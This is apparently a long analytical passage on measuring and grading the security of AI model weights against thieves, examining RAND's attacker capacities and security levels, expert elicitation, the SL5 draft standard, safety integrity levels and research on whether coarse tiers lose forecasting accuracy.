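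Relative metrics also require less information, since they compare systems without stating how secure either is. William Sanders, a computer scientist who builds models of attacks, used this kind of argument to defend quantification in *Quantitative Security Metrics* (2014). An engineer choosing between two designs needs to know which is better, and a model might rank them correctly even if its absolute figures are wrong.

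Suppose a thief has to steal a login, with probability *p*, and then get a second person's approval, with probability *q*. The chance of success is *pq*. A second design adds a hardware check that the thief passes with probability *r*, so the chance becomes *pqr*. Since *r* can't be more than 1, an engineer can tell that the second design is at least as strong without estimating any of the probabilities, provided the new hardware doesn't create another way in.

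Now suppose a third design replaces the approver with an automatic monitor, which the thief evades with probability *m*. This design is better than the first only if *m* is smaller than *q*, which could depend on whether the thief is better at deceiving people or software. In his slides on the subject, Sanders asks whether relative measures can be shown to hold up across a wide variety of situations, and calls this robustness "key to good design". Of the two comparisons here, only the one with the hardware check is robust in this sense.

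A relative metric can't show whether the better design is good enough or worth the money, but it may be a start. Jansen points out that people could tell warmer from colder before anyone had defined temperature.

### Estimating the cyber risk from AI

Some researchers have tried to estimate absolute risks that are too new to have much of a record. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), SaferAI, a research non-profit, built nine models of how AI might help people carry out cyberattacks. The method is roughly as follows:

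1. Choose a kind of attacker, a kind of target and a type of harm.
2. Divide the attack into steps, using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods.
3. Estimate the situation without AI assistance: the number of attackers, how often they try, their chance of success at each step, and the harm from a successful attack.
4. Describe an AI system by its results on Cybench and BountyBench, two tests of hacking ability.
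5. Ask experts how access to that system would change the estimates. The experts answer separately, see one another's reasoning and then revise their answers. Language models playing the part of experts provide further estimates.
6. Draw a value from the range for each quantity many times, combine the values each time, and compare the resulting spread of harm with the situation without AI.

Suppose, using invented figures, that 10 criminal groups each make 20 attempts a year. Each attempt has three steps, with success rates of 50%, 40% and 10%, so 2% of attempts succeed. At $1 million for each success, the expected harm is $4 million a year. Suppose AI then increases the number of groups to 12 and the attempts by each to 30, and raises the success rates to 60%, 50% and 15%. The expected harm rises to $16.2 million a year, about four times as much, although no single input has risen by more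 than half.

Errors multiply in the same way. If the experts had overestimated all five new figures by 20%, the result would be about 2.5 times too high. Drawing values at random from their ranges shows how uncertain the experts are, but it can't correct a mistake they all share.

SaferAI found that AI made attacks more effective, faster and able to reach more targets. Nobody appears to have checked the models' estimates of harm against later attacks. Researchers could compare the human experts' answers with the language models', but agreement would be weak evidence that either was right, since the language models learned from what people had written.

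A forecast of next year's total harm from ransomware can be compared with what happens, but the increase due to AI would be difficult to check even with perfect records, because nobody can observe how many attacks there would have been that year without AI. The models' assumptions are still explicit, so a critic can say which estimate is wrong and see how much changing it affects the result. For the more common crimes, some estimates, such as the number of attempts, could also be tested against police or insurance records.

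### Whether the evidence carries over to states

The measures that have done best so far concern frequent events, mostly caused by ordinary criminals, whose results are known within a year. State theft of model weights has none of these features. In Liu and colleagues' largest collection, only 16 of about 650 incidents were espionage, and more than half were attacks on web applications. They say their method isn't aimed at highly targeted, politically motivated attacks, and give the 2014 breach of Sony Pictures as an example. Their program did flag Sony, whose attackers the US government linked to North Korea. But it also flagged a tenth of the organisations with no reported incident, so flagging Sony is weak evidence that it can predict such attacks.

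*Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover* (Doerfler et al., 2019) examined more than 350,000 real attempts to hijack Google accounts. According to Google's summary, a code sent by text message stopped 100% of automated attacks, 96% of bulk phishing and 76% of targeted attacks. These are three points on something like the security function that Littlewood and colleagues proposed, with protection falling as the attacker puts in more effort. Google described groups that offered to break into a single account for about $750. The targeted attackers may therefore have been much weaker than a state's intelligence service, and extending the curve to a state would be a guess.

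A metric validated on crime can identify developers that are too weak to keep out a state, but it can't show that any developer is strong enough. A state can generally do whatever a criminal group can, so if criminals get past a defence 20% of the time, a state that tries as hard should succeed at least as often, unless it avoids the criminals' methods because they are too easy to notice. But a state might also get past a defence that always stops criminals. The metric may also rank the strong developers incorrectly, since the developer that is better at stopping criminals could be worse at stopping spies.

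Controls that work against criminals also help when a state uses the same methods. Russian spies got into Microsoft's network by guessing the password of an old test account. Multifactor authentication would probably have stopped them there, though they might have tried something else. In the SolarWinds operation, by contrast, the spies hid their back door in a software update, so customers let them in by installing it promptly, as standard security advice recommends.

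## What a security tier claims

Nobody can check a security score against a long list of state thefts of model weights, so people who plan for such thefts tend to use grades instead of probabilities. A security tier is one of a few ordered grades of protection, and recent schemes usually define each tier by the attacker it should stop. The best-known tiers for AI developers come from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, the 2024 study that counted the leaks of Meta's and Mistral's models. RAND graded attackers, listed ways to steal weights, estimated which attackers could use each, and described five levels of protection.

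### Five attackers and five levels

RAND grades attackers by operational capacity, or OC. The grade applies to a single operation, so a capable group of hackers counts as OC2 in a low-priority attack and may count as OC3 when it tries harder.

| Capacity | People | Time | Budget (at most) | Typical operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 | Amateur attempt |
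| OC2 | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | $10,000 | Professional looking for easy targets |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | $1 million | Crime syndicate or disgruntled employee |
| OC4 | 100, from various professions | A year | $10 million | Standard operation by a leading intelligence agency |
| OC5 | 1,000, with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | Top priority of one of the most capable states |

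The budget covers only the operation itself, not the tools and access that a state built up earlier and can reuse many times. An analyst might price a way to break into the Chrome browser at $500,000, but a state that already owns one can use it again for much less. Littlewood and colleagues wanted to count such preparation as part of the attacker's effort, whereas RAND describes it separately, as infrastructure.

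RAND describes the capacities as "thresholds along a continuum", so an attacker can fall between two of them. The developer's earlier claim about its weights file concerned ten skilled criminals working from outside for a year, while OC3 covers ten professionals working for several months. The criminals are therefore a little beyond OC3 but far short of OC4, and a defence that stops an OC3 attacker might not stop them.

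Insiders don't fit the scale well. A senior researcher may know little about hacking but already have access that ten professionals would struggle to get. RAND put insiders and crime syndicates in the same category because robust defences against them need similar investment, although the defences only partly overlap.

Each security level (SL) corresponds to the capacity with the same number. An SL1 system "can likely thwart" amateur attempts, and an SL3 system can likely thwart crime syndicates or insiders. SL2 and SL4 systems can likely thwart only most operations of the matching capacity. An SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" top-priority operations by the most capable states. SL5 therefore offers weaker assurance than SL4, against a stronger attacker. None of the definitions gives a probability for "likely" or "plausibly", so even SL3 is vaguer than the developer's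 claim that criminals would fail nine times in ten.

### Where the feasibility scores come from

RAND listed 38 attack vectors, or ways to get closer to the weights, in nine categories. They range from exploiting out-of-date software to bribing staff, planting a job candidate and sending in soldiers. Each vector has a feasibility score from 1 to 5 for each of the five capacities, which makes 190 scores.

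The scores come from expert elicitation, a structured way of collecting specialists' judgements. RAND interviewed 32 experts (31, according to its conclusion), of whom 14 worked at frontier AI companies and six were government specialists in information security. RAND first asked the experts for estimates, then showed them tentative scores to correct, and later held workshops where they could discuss the scores in person.

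Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, because RAND encouraged them to focus on scores they thought were wrong. Some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers. The published scores are therefore rough, rounded averages, which RAND calls a conceptual "center of mass" of opinion. RAND disregarded claims that known attacks contradicted, such as a claim that a certain kind of attacker could not do something it had already done several times.

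Asking experts to comment on tentative scores was a sensible use of their time, but it makes the support for any one score hard to judge. An expert who didn't comment on a score may have agreed with it or known nothing about the subject. Seeing a tentative score first may also have drawn some experts towards it. The results table gives one whole number for each combination, without a range or the number of experts behind it.

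RAND reports that the experts differed relatively little on ordinary hacking but widely on supply chains, physical break-ins and the recruitment of insiders. They also agreed much more about OC1 to OC3 than about OC4 and OC5, so the scores for states are the least certain.

### One vector across the five capacities

The table illustrates the scheme with RAND's scores for finding and exploiting an individual zero-day, alongside examples of relevant measures at the matching security level.

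| Attacker | Score | Chance of success | Relevant measures at the matching level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | 1 | Up to 20% | Processor features that make flaws harder to exploit |
| OC2 | 2 | 20–40% | Bug bounties |
| OC3 | 4 | 60–80% | Two independent layers of security |
| OC4 | 5 | Over 80% | Four independent layers, and staff who can find zero-days |
| OC5 | 5 | Over 80% | Eight independent layers, and an active search for crucial flaws |

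OC4 and OC5 have the same score here but differ on a related vector, direct access to zero-days at scale, where OC3 scores 2, OC4 scores 4 and OC5 scores 5.

A score of 4 means that one operation by a crime syndicate has roughly a 60–80% chance of using a zero-day to get closer to the weights, not that it has that chance of stealing them. The experts assumed that the target was an average technology company with only SL1 protection. If the vector involved defeating a specific defence, they assumed that the company had that defence.

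Multiplying the scores along a chain of attacks would also be a mistake, because it would count some obstacles twice. Each score already allows for the attacker's willingness to take the risk and ability to carry out any earlier attacks that this one requires. Bribery scores 4 for OC3 as well, so an analyst who made this mistake might take 70% for each attack and conclude that a syndicate has a 49% chance of succeeding at both.

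The OC3 column combines the abilities of different attackers, because RAND scored each vector for whichever member of the category would be best at it. That might be a hacking group for zero-days and an employee for physical access to a server.

RAND uses the scores to help assign defences to security levels. It treats a vector as feasible for an attacker if the score is above 1, and places defences against it at the lowest level whose attacker could feasibly use it. Defences against zero-days therefore start at SL2. Nine vectors in the table score 1 for OC1 to OC3 and higher for at least one of the state capacities, though RAND counts eight in its text. Planting a job candidate is one of them, so under this rule defences against it don't start until SL4.

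A score of 1 still allows up to a 20% chance of success. If five groups independently try an attack that has a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. RAND notes that repeated attempts raise the total chance, but the scores in its rule are for a single operation.

### The goal and the benchmark

Each security level combines a goal with what RAND calls a benchmark. SL3's goal is to stop crime syndicates and insiders. Its benchmark is a list of controls that would probably achieve this. The list includes everything from SL1 and SL2 and adds measures such as approval by more than one person for sensitive access, software that makes the weights harder to copy, a programme to detect disloyal staff, and test attacks by an elite outside team that can see the system's design and code. The developer's two-person approval would be one item on this list.

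A goal needs no evidence, because it only states what the defence is for. Evidence can show whether the attackers are realistic, and RAND has plenty of it, including hundreds of real attacks that used the vectors on its list.

There is much less evidence that the benchmark achieves the goal. The feasibility scores mostly concern attacks on a company at SL1, so they don't show how often the same attackers would get into a company at SL3. To choose the controls, RAND drew on official guidance, security reports, academic research and repeated consultation with its experts. It says it relied on general engagement with the experts' feedback, not a strict formula. Its method did not include testing the SL3 benchmark by building a system that met it and hiring ten professionals to attack that system.

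Some of the controls, such as multifactor authentication, have evidence behind them individually, but a study of one control can't show that the whole list would stop an OC3 attack. RAND warns that extra protection against one category of attack doesn't make up for a gap in another. If there is a less secure copy of the weights on another server, a thief can take that copy however well the developer protects the original.

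The experts largely agreed on the benchmarks for SL1 and SL2, differed over details at SL3, and disagreed fundamentally about SL4 and SL5. Some thought that the SL3 benchmark would be enough against every attacker, which would make the controls added at SL4 and SL5 unnecessary. Others thought that no system could significantly hinder an OC5 operation, in which case those controls can't achieve the goal of SL5. Some experts also insisted that at most a few dozen people should have access to the weights, while others thought such a limit unnecessary or impractical.

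RAND says that the benchmarks are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, and that they should inform security teams' decisions without replacing them. It also said in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, partly because some of the necessary equipment did not exist.

A developer that says it is "at SL3" could mean that it has adopted the goal, installed the controls, or shown that the attackers would fail. The benchmark is most useful for finding weaknesses. A developer that lacks many of the SL3 controls, with nothing equivalent in their place, probably can't stop an OC3 attack, but even a developer that has every control may be unable to stop one.

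Testing the goal directly would be expensive. Supporting a claim that nine in ten attempts fail would take 29 failed attempts, which would cost $29 million at RAND's maximum budget for OC3 and $29 billion at its maximum for OC5. For OC5, the developer would also have to find teams to hire that have the skills and infrastructure of a leading state.

### Levels for protecting ideas

A thief may want a developer's training methods as well as its models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's scheme to techniques and know-how that improve AI systems. It keeps the five operational capacities and defines five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5. Of the 44 attack vectors it lists, 38 come from the earlier scheme. The six new ones include drawing a secret out of someone in conversation and reading it over a researcher's shoulder.

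Stealing weights requires copying terabytes of data, but an important idea could leak in an overheard phone call. The insight levels therefore depend heavily on limiting how much any one person knows. ISL2 includes informal rules about sharing research only with teams that need it. ISL5 prohibits working in more than one of the most secret areas and working remotely on secret techniques. It also includes travel restrictions and on-site living quarters.

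The researchers consulted 20 experts, ten of them at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. The experts rated, yes or no, whether each attack was feasible and whether defenders could mitigate it, and the researchers combined the answers and converted them to a five-point scale. They then used the difference between the attacker's apparent capability and the apparent strength of the defences, or "gap score", to find levels that were too weak or too strong.

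Gap scores are an improvement in one respect, because they set estimates of attack and defence side by side, but they are still opinions, and yes-or-no answers lose information. Suppose the conversion simply used the share of experts who said yes. The scale would then measure agreement more than probability. If all 20 experts gave an attack a 60% chance of success and called it feasible, it would get the top score, the same as an attack they all thought certain to work. If ten were sure it would work and ten were sure it wouldn't, it would score in the middle.

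Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call their framework "conditional rather than prescriptive". It describes what an organisation would probably need if it wanted to protect a given insight from a given attacker, but the organisation decides whether the protection is worth the cost. A developer might reasonably choose the fourth level for its weights and only the second for its insights if it thinks thieves are more likely to want the weights.

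### Who uses the levels

Companies and regulators have to decide which level a model needs. In 2023 Anthropic and OpenAI published policies that tied stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities, and RAND designed its levels to fit policies of this kind. The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework refers to RAND's levels when it recommends security for models with particular dangerous capabilities. Companies that sign the European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to state which attackers their security should stop, including insiders and non-state outside groups, which are roughly the attackers in OC3.

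The case for shared levels is that a theft could harm people outside the company. General schemes, such as NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, increasingly let each organisation set its own requirements. RAND thinks this is reasonable when a company is responsible mainly for its own finances, but two companies can then reach very different conclusions about what would stop the same attacker. With fixed levels, however, a company may work through the list and neglect a danger specific to its own system.

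### What older grades mean

Similar-looking numbers can mean different things in different schemes. The Orange Book had seven classes, from D for minimal protection up to A1 for "verified design". Higher classes generally required both more security features and better evidence that they worked. The step from B3 to A1, however, added no features, only greater assurance. The makers of an A1 system had specified its design formally and used mathematical methods to verify it.

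The Common Criteria separate what a product is supposed to protect from how thoroughly it was evaluated. A document called a security target sets out what the product should protect and against which threats, while an evaluation assurance level, from EAL1 to EAL7, indicates how thoroughly the evaluators examined it. A product can therefore have a high level for modest security claims. In 2002, Windows 2000 received an EAL4 certificate based on requirements that assumed well-managed, non-hostile users and only casual or accidental attempts to break in. The certificate could be accurate and still offer little assurance against determined attackers.

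Common Criteria evaluators look for exploitable flaws, and at higher levels they have to consider attackers with more time, expertise and equipment. But they check one product, whereas RAND's levels cover a whole organisation, including staff who might take bribes.

IEC 62443, an international series of standards for industrial control systems, is closer to RAND's approach. Its first level covers casual or accidental misuse. The other three cover deliberate attacks, with simple means and few resources at the second level, sophisticated means and moderate resources at the third, and sophisticated means and extensive resources at the fourth. The definitions also include the attacker's skill and motivation, but they don't specify how much money or how many people count as "moderate", which makes them harder to dispute than RAND's figures.

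The industrial standard gives separate names to the level that a plant's owner wants, the level that a component could provide if configured properly, and the level that the installed system reaches. It also allows separate levels for seven kinds of requirement. A plant might need level 3 for access control and level 2 for data confidentiality, a difference that a single number would hide.

### Why safety levels can carry numbers

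Safety engineers also use four levels, but theirs come with probabilities. Under the international standard IEC 61508, a rarely needed safety function has a safety integrity level, or SIL, based on how often it may fail when needed. At SIL 1, it may fail between once in 10 times and once in 100. Each higher level is ten times stricter, so at SIL 4 it may fail between once in 10,000 times and once in 100,000.

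Consider a valve that should shut when the pressure in a pipe gets too high. Suppose engineers follow 1,000 such valves for five years and 50 of them jam. The failure rate is about 1% a year, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.7% to 1.3%. A jammed valve stays unnoticed until the next inspection, which on average is half an inspection interval away. If λ is the yearly failure rate and *T* is the number of years between inspections, the chance that the valve is jammed when somebody needs it is about

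λ*T* / 2.

With yearly inspections this is 0.5%, or one in 200, which falls within SIL 2. Monthly inspections would reduce it to about one in 2,400, which falls within SIL 3, although the standard has other requirements.

The calculation works because valves of the same type are similar, wear out in similar ways and fail often enough to be counted. It also works because nobody chooses when they fail. Corrosion is no more likely to jam the valve during an emergency than at any other time, whereas a saboteur would choose the emergency.

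Even safety engineers don't calculate everything this way. A mistake in a controller's software affects every copy and causes a failure whenever the right conditions arise, so engineers can't estimate how likely that failure is by counting worn-out parts. For such mistakes, IEC 61508 recommends stricter design and testing methods at higher levels. This approach is closer to RAND's benchmarks, since engineers have to judge whether the recommended methods will achieve the goal.

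In 2017 attackers put malicious code called Triton into safety controllers at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The controllers were a type rated for functions up to SIL 3. That rating might have been a good guide to how often their parts would fail by chance, but it didn't measure how hard it would be for someone to reprogram them.

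## Whether coarse tiers are honest or falsely precise

Engineers can attach a probability to a safety valve's level because they have watched a thousand similar valves. Nobody has watched a thousand state attacks on model weights, so it may seem more honest for RAND's security levels to come without probabilities. The US National Intelligence Council gave a similar reason in 2007 for using words instead of numbers. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, quote its explanation that "assigning precise numerical ratings to such judgments would imply more rigor than we intend". Applied to security, the argument runs:

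1. The evidence separates attackers, and the defences that would stop them, only roughly.
2. A report should be no finer than its evidence.
3. Five tiers are about as fine as the evidence.
4. So it is honest to report a system's security as one of five tiers.

A security estimate is falsely precise when it is more specific than its evidence supports. Putting the chance that spies will steal the weights next year at 13.7% after interviewing a few specialists is clearly falsely precise. Assigning a coarse tier such as "SL3" may be too.

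### How rough the evidence is

The evidence on how well a whole system would withstand a state attack is certainly rough. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, so outsiders are trying to grade defences against operations they have mostly never heard of.

Parts of a system can be much easier to measure than its overall security. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the non-profit SL5 Task Force, proposes a physical limit on how fast data can leave the machines that hold an AI model's weights. If the weights take up 2 terabytes and the limit is 1 gigabyte a day, copying them through that connection would take 2,000 days, or about five and a half years. Engineers can measure the limit, so this figure is not falsely precise, although it doesn't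 apply to a thief who walks out with a disk. The figure is lost when a system is described only by its tier.

### What forecasters lose by rounding

Friedman and colleagues tested something close to the rule that a report should be no more precise than its evidence. They used 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made on 380 yes-or-no questions about world politics, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a particular date. The forecasts came from a tournament that a US intelligence research agency sponsored between 2011 and 2015.

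Friedman and colleagues divided the scale from 0% to 100% into a few bands, replaced each forecaster's percentage with the midpoint of its band, and recalculated the Brier scores, which are lower for better forecasts. With three bands, for example, every forecast above 67% became 83.3%. The table shows how much worse the average score became.

| Equal bands | Way of speaking they imitate | All forecasters | Untrained people working alone | Superforecasters (top 2% each year) |
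|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | "We judge that..." | 31.4% | 15.0% | 562% |
| 3 | Low, moderate or high confidence | 11.8% | 5.9% | 236% |
| 7 | "Unlikely", "likely", "very likely" and so on | 1.9% | 0.5% | 40% |

The average loss with seven bands, 1.9%, could be due to chance, but the median loss, 1.2%, was statistically significant. Friedman and colleagues did not report results for five bands, the number in RAND's feasibility scores, but the average loss would presumably fall between 1.9% and 11.8%.

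The superforecasters' losses look so large because their original errors were so small. If a forecaster gives an event a 2% chance and it doesn't happen, her score is 0.0004. With two bands, her forecast becomes 25% and her score rises to 0.0625, 156 times as high. A few cases like this can dominate an average. The superforecasters' median loss with two bands was 142%.

Rounding usually hurts mediocre forecasters too, because it adds a new error to the one they already make. Suppose a forecaster is typically wrong by 10 percentage points, which adds 0.1², or 0.01, to her average score. If her forecasts fall evenly across bands 20 points wide, rounding them adds about

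0.2² / 12 ≈ 0.0033.

Rounding an estimate adds new error to the error already there. Rounding helps only if it happens to correct a bias, such as overconfidence.

The rule conflates how finely someone states a number with how much certainty they claim for it. An expert who says "about 12%, but it could be anywhere from 2% to 40%" gives a fairly fine number but claims very little certainty. A better rule would be to claim no more certainty than the evidence supports, which does not favour tiers over numbers. Barbara Mellers, a member of Friedman's team, told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that concerns about false precision "can be real", but that using too few categories makes geopolitical forecasts less accurate.

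### Predictions that nobody can score

Forecasts of weight theft differ from the tournament's. People made the tournament forecasts an average of 76 days before the questions closed, and judges could check the answer to every question. Friedman and colleagues say their data can't show what happens with forecasts several years ahead.

People with more skill and practice lost the most from rounding. Those who had an hour of training in probability lost more, as did those who worked in a team. People who answered more questions also lost more, although Friedman and colleagues point out that this may partly be because small losses are easier to detect in a larger sample. A security expert who predicts state thefts gets no scores to learn from, so he may resemble the untrained people working alone, who lost only 0.5% with seven bands.

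Thefts of weights are also rare, and the evidence on very low forecasts is mixed. Friedman told the museum that precision helped especially with very rare events. The superforecasters' results fit this, since their forecasts of 14% or less became 86% worse on average when the researchers rounded them into a single band. For forecasters as a whole, the same rounding made the average score 3.4% worse but the median 0.5% better. Under another scoring rule, which penalizes confident mistakes severely, rounding improved both the average and the median. So it may be useful to read an ordinary expert's "1%" as "somewhere below 15%".

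Some people go further and doubt that a unique event can have a probability at all. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) note that others reply that every event is unique or not depending on the reference class. The tournament is a good answer to this doubt because its questions were about unique events, and rounding the forecasts still lost information. But it isn't evidence that rounding anyone's estimates for weight theft would lose information too.

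Security researchers could repeat the study in their own field by asking experts to forecast the results of 200 exercises in which hired teams attack different companies, then rounding the forecasts into five bands. If rounding hardly changed the accuracy scores, five bands would be precise enough to express what those experts know about hired teams, though the result might not apply to spies.

### A grade on a boundary

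Even if rough evidence did call for rough reports, five might be the wrong number of tiers. In RAND's feasibility scores, 1 means that an attack has up to a 20% chance of success and 2 means 20–40%. If five experts estimate a crime syndicate's chance of carrying out some attack at 2%, 5%, 10%, 35% and 40%, the average is 18.4% and the score is 1. If the expert who said 10% now says 20%, the average rises to 20.4% and the score to 2.

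That change could affect what a developer has to install, because under RAND's rule for assigning defences, those against this attack would now start at SL3 instead of a higher level. The experts' estimates run from 2% to 40%, on both sides of the boundary, so they don't favour either score. A single digit can therefore be falsely precise, since it looks the same whether or not the five experts agreed. RAND didn't calculate strict averages, but any method that ends in one whole number has this problem.

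The security levels have a similar weakness at the top. RAND's experts disagreed so deeply about SL4 and SL5 that separate grades are hard to justify as measures of strength, though they may still be useful as lists of precautions. The lower grades may be coarser than necessary. Google was able to measure separately what percentage of automated attacks, bulk phishing attacks and targeted attacks on its accounts a text-message code stopped.

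Bands also group risks that call for different decisions. A 1% chance of theft and a 10% chance both score 1. If a theft would cost $1 billion, the expected loss is $10 million in the first case and $100 million in the second. A control that halves the chance of theft would save an expected $5 million or $50 million, so at a price of $20 million it is worth buying only in the second case. Yet 19% and 21% get different scores, although the expected losses are nearly the same.

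Safety engineers reduce this problem by making each level ten times stricter than the last. RAND's scale could do the same only if experts could tell a 1% chance from a 10% chance, which they may not be able to do for attacks by states.

### What "likely" leaves out

RAND says that a system at SL3 "can likely thwart" crime syndicates or insiders, but leaves readers to decide what probability "likely" means. Under the National Intelligence Council guidelines that Friedman and colleagues used, the word covers roughly 57% to 71%. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses it for anything from 66% to 100%.

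Misreadings of such words can be serious. Before the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put its chance of success at about 30%. They reported to President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance of success", which he took to mean that the odds were good. The general who wrote the report had expected people to read the phrase as "not too good".

It is also unclear whether "likely" refers to one attack or to all the attacks in a year. A developer can be likely to stop any one attack but very unlikely to stop them all. According to RAND, the top cyber-capable nations can carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year. If five of these target an SL4 developer in a year, and it has an independent 71% chance of stopping each, its chance of stopping all five is 0.71⁵, or about 18%.

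A commenter on the LessWrong post *When AI 10x's AI R&D, What Do We Do* wanted "state-proof" security, defined as an 80–90% chance that a top-priority Chinese effort to steal the weights would fail over two years. The commenter said this roughly corresponded to RAND's SL5. When another commenter asked what "top priority" meant, the first described it as one of the year's three most prioritised cyberattacks, carried out by an attacker in RAND's OC5 category.

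The comment specifies an attacker, a goal, a period and a probability, whereas RAND says only that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" such operations. An 80–90% chance of preventing theft for two years means a 10–20% chance of theft over that period, or about 5–11% a year if the risk is constant. A developer could compare that risk with the cost of the defences.

It also gave the other commenter, who had worked in formal security, a definite claim that was much easier to dispute than one qualified by "plausibly". This person replied that nobody would get 80% protection for two years against such an attacker, and that RAND's measures would not achieve it.

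Neither commenter offered evidence for a figure. The first commenter's 80–90% needs none if it is a goal, but it looks falsely precise as an estimate of what RAND's SL5 measures would achieve. The range is only ten points wide, while RAND's experts disagreed about whether any measures would work.

People also infer forecasts from tiers that don't support them. In another LessWrong comment, Asher Brass, presumably lead author on RAND's later study of algorithmic insights, warned that if AI companies reach only SL4, we should expect OC5 attackers to steal the weights once they make it a top priority. The worry is sensible, but SL4's definition concerns OC4 attackers, so a company that meets it could have a 30% or a 95% chance of failure against OC5 attackers.

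Without numbers, it is also hard to tell when a definition has changed. Thiergart and colleagues describe SL5 as security that "could plausibly thwart" top-priority operations by the most capable institutions. They omit "be claimed to" and "most" from RAND's definition. They may have meant only to shorten it, but their version seems stronger. The difference would have been obvious if RAND had written 60% and they had written 80%.

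### Requirements that accumulate

A tier's list of controls is open to Herley's objection that events can justify adding a security requirement but never removing one. SL5, for example, requires eight independent layers of security. Suppose six would be enough to stop an OC5 attacker. A developer with six layers and no known theft couldn't prove that six were enough, but if spies stole from a developer with eight, many people would call for ten.

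Thiergart and colleagues add requirements for SL5. The network must have no connection to outside networks, and links between sites must pass through encryption devices from two different suppliers. Only staff with the highest of five clearance levels may enter the most sensitive areas without an escort. Their draft concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, and they say many other controls are also necessary.

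The draft rightly says that new evidence may change its requirements, and it lists open questions. One is whether any long-distance network link can be secure against a state. The draft requires large transfers out of the most protected machines to travel on encrypted disks, which might make it infeasible to train one model across distant sites. Evidence that such links can be secure might therefore allow a valuable relaxation of this requirement. But the draft's introduction doesn't specify what evidence would be enough, so a cautious reviewer could always ask for more.

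The limit on outgoing data is easier to relax than the number of security layers because only the limit is based on a calculation. If the weights grew from 2 terabytes to 20, the developer could raise the limit from 1 gigabyte a day to 10 and a thief would still need 2,000 days. Someone who accepted the original reasoning would have to accept the looser limit.

Herley's objection is about what evidence can justify, but in practice organisations often drop requirements because they are expensive. The sceptical commenter on LessWrong remembered telling organisations that only one measure would give them the assurance they wanted. The organisations would refuse it, install something far weaker and treat the two as equivalent. The commenter also complained that documents defining security levels tend to equate security with "enforcement of policy". A long list of requirements can then result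 in a high rating for weak security.

### Tiers as targets and promises

Much of the recent support for security levels treats them as targets. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach the top level, SL5. The task force wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. Secure buildings and specialised chips take years to plan, so work on them has to start before anyone can calculate the risk. A shared target helps chip makers, builders and governments prepare for the same thing. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues likewise advise organisations that might eventually need the higher levels to start planning now for the items that take longest.

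Grades also let people recognise partial progress. *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, a forum post from the year after RAND's study, says that AI companies are a long way from stopping states but that their security level still matters. A pass/fail test of whether a company could stop the strongest spies would give SL1 and SL3 companies the same result, even though criminals could steal from the SL1 company much more easily.

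These are good reasons for having tiers, but they don't require anyone to know how strong a system is.

Critics have focused on what companies promise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of 12 AI companies on 65 criteria, with totals from 8% to 34%. All 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Their thresholds often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition.

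Stelling and colleagues want each company to state the greatest risk it will accept, as a probability and severity of harm. A company that promises only a set of precautions has still accepted some risk, but outsiders can't tell how much. A written limit also makes it obvious if the company later relaxes its standards. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments without clear justification.

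The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard. The researchers, who work at SaferAI, adapted it from a framework that one of them had helped to propose. They also assessed only the companies' written policies, not their conduct. A company that copied its rivals' best practice on every criterion would still score only 39% for risk analysis and evaluation, the lowest such figure in the four areas they examined. The researchers suggest that the necessary methods may still be under development. If so, a company could state its limit today but be unable to show that it was staying within that limit.

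### Four ways to describe one file

The developer could describe the protection of its weights file in any of these ways:

- *A tier:* "The file has SL3 protection."
- *A point estimate:* "The chance of theft is 12%."
- *An interval:* "The chance of theft is between 2% and 40%."
- *A tier with its meaning stated:* "We have installed the SL3 controls. If ten professionals with $1 million attack the file between January and June 2027, the chance that they copy it is between 2% and 40%."

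For comparison, assume that all four refer to the same attack, that it is certain to happen, and that a theft would cost $1 billion. The developer is considering a control that would halve the attack's chance of success.

The point estimate puts the control's savings at $60 million, so the developer should buy it at any lower price. The interval puts the savings between $10 million and $200 million, so the developer should buy it for $5 million and refuse it for $300 million, but can't tell whether to buy it for $50 million. The point estimate implies a decision even at prices where the evidence can't support one. A tier alone doesn't show whether the control is worth buying at any price, though its list of controls may still help a small company that can't afford to commission its own estimates.

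Some theorists use imprecise probabilities, which represent a belief as a set of probabilities instead of one. They then need a rule for cases like the $50 million control. One rule is to choose the option with the least bad worst case. Here that means assuming a 40% chance of theft, so the developer would pay up to $200 million. If a pessimistic expert raised the top of the range to 80%, it would pay up to $400 million. Under this rule, greater uncertainty can require the developer to spend more.

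Another objection to intervals is that a range has the same expected value as its midpoint if every value in it is equally likely, as Friedman and colleagues note. For one attack, the developer might as well say 21%. But the difference between a range and its midpoint matters if there are several attacks. If the chance is known to be 21% and five attacks are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is 69%. Now suppose the developer thinks the chance is equally likely to be 2% or 40%. The average is still 21%, but the probability of at least one success in five is 51%, because the file is either very well or very badly protected.

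The interval also shows the developer that finding out more would be worthwhile. Five hired teams would all fail about 90% of the time if each had a 2% chance of success, but only about 8% of the time if each had a 40% chance. A developer that had recorded only "21%" might not have thought of hiring them.

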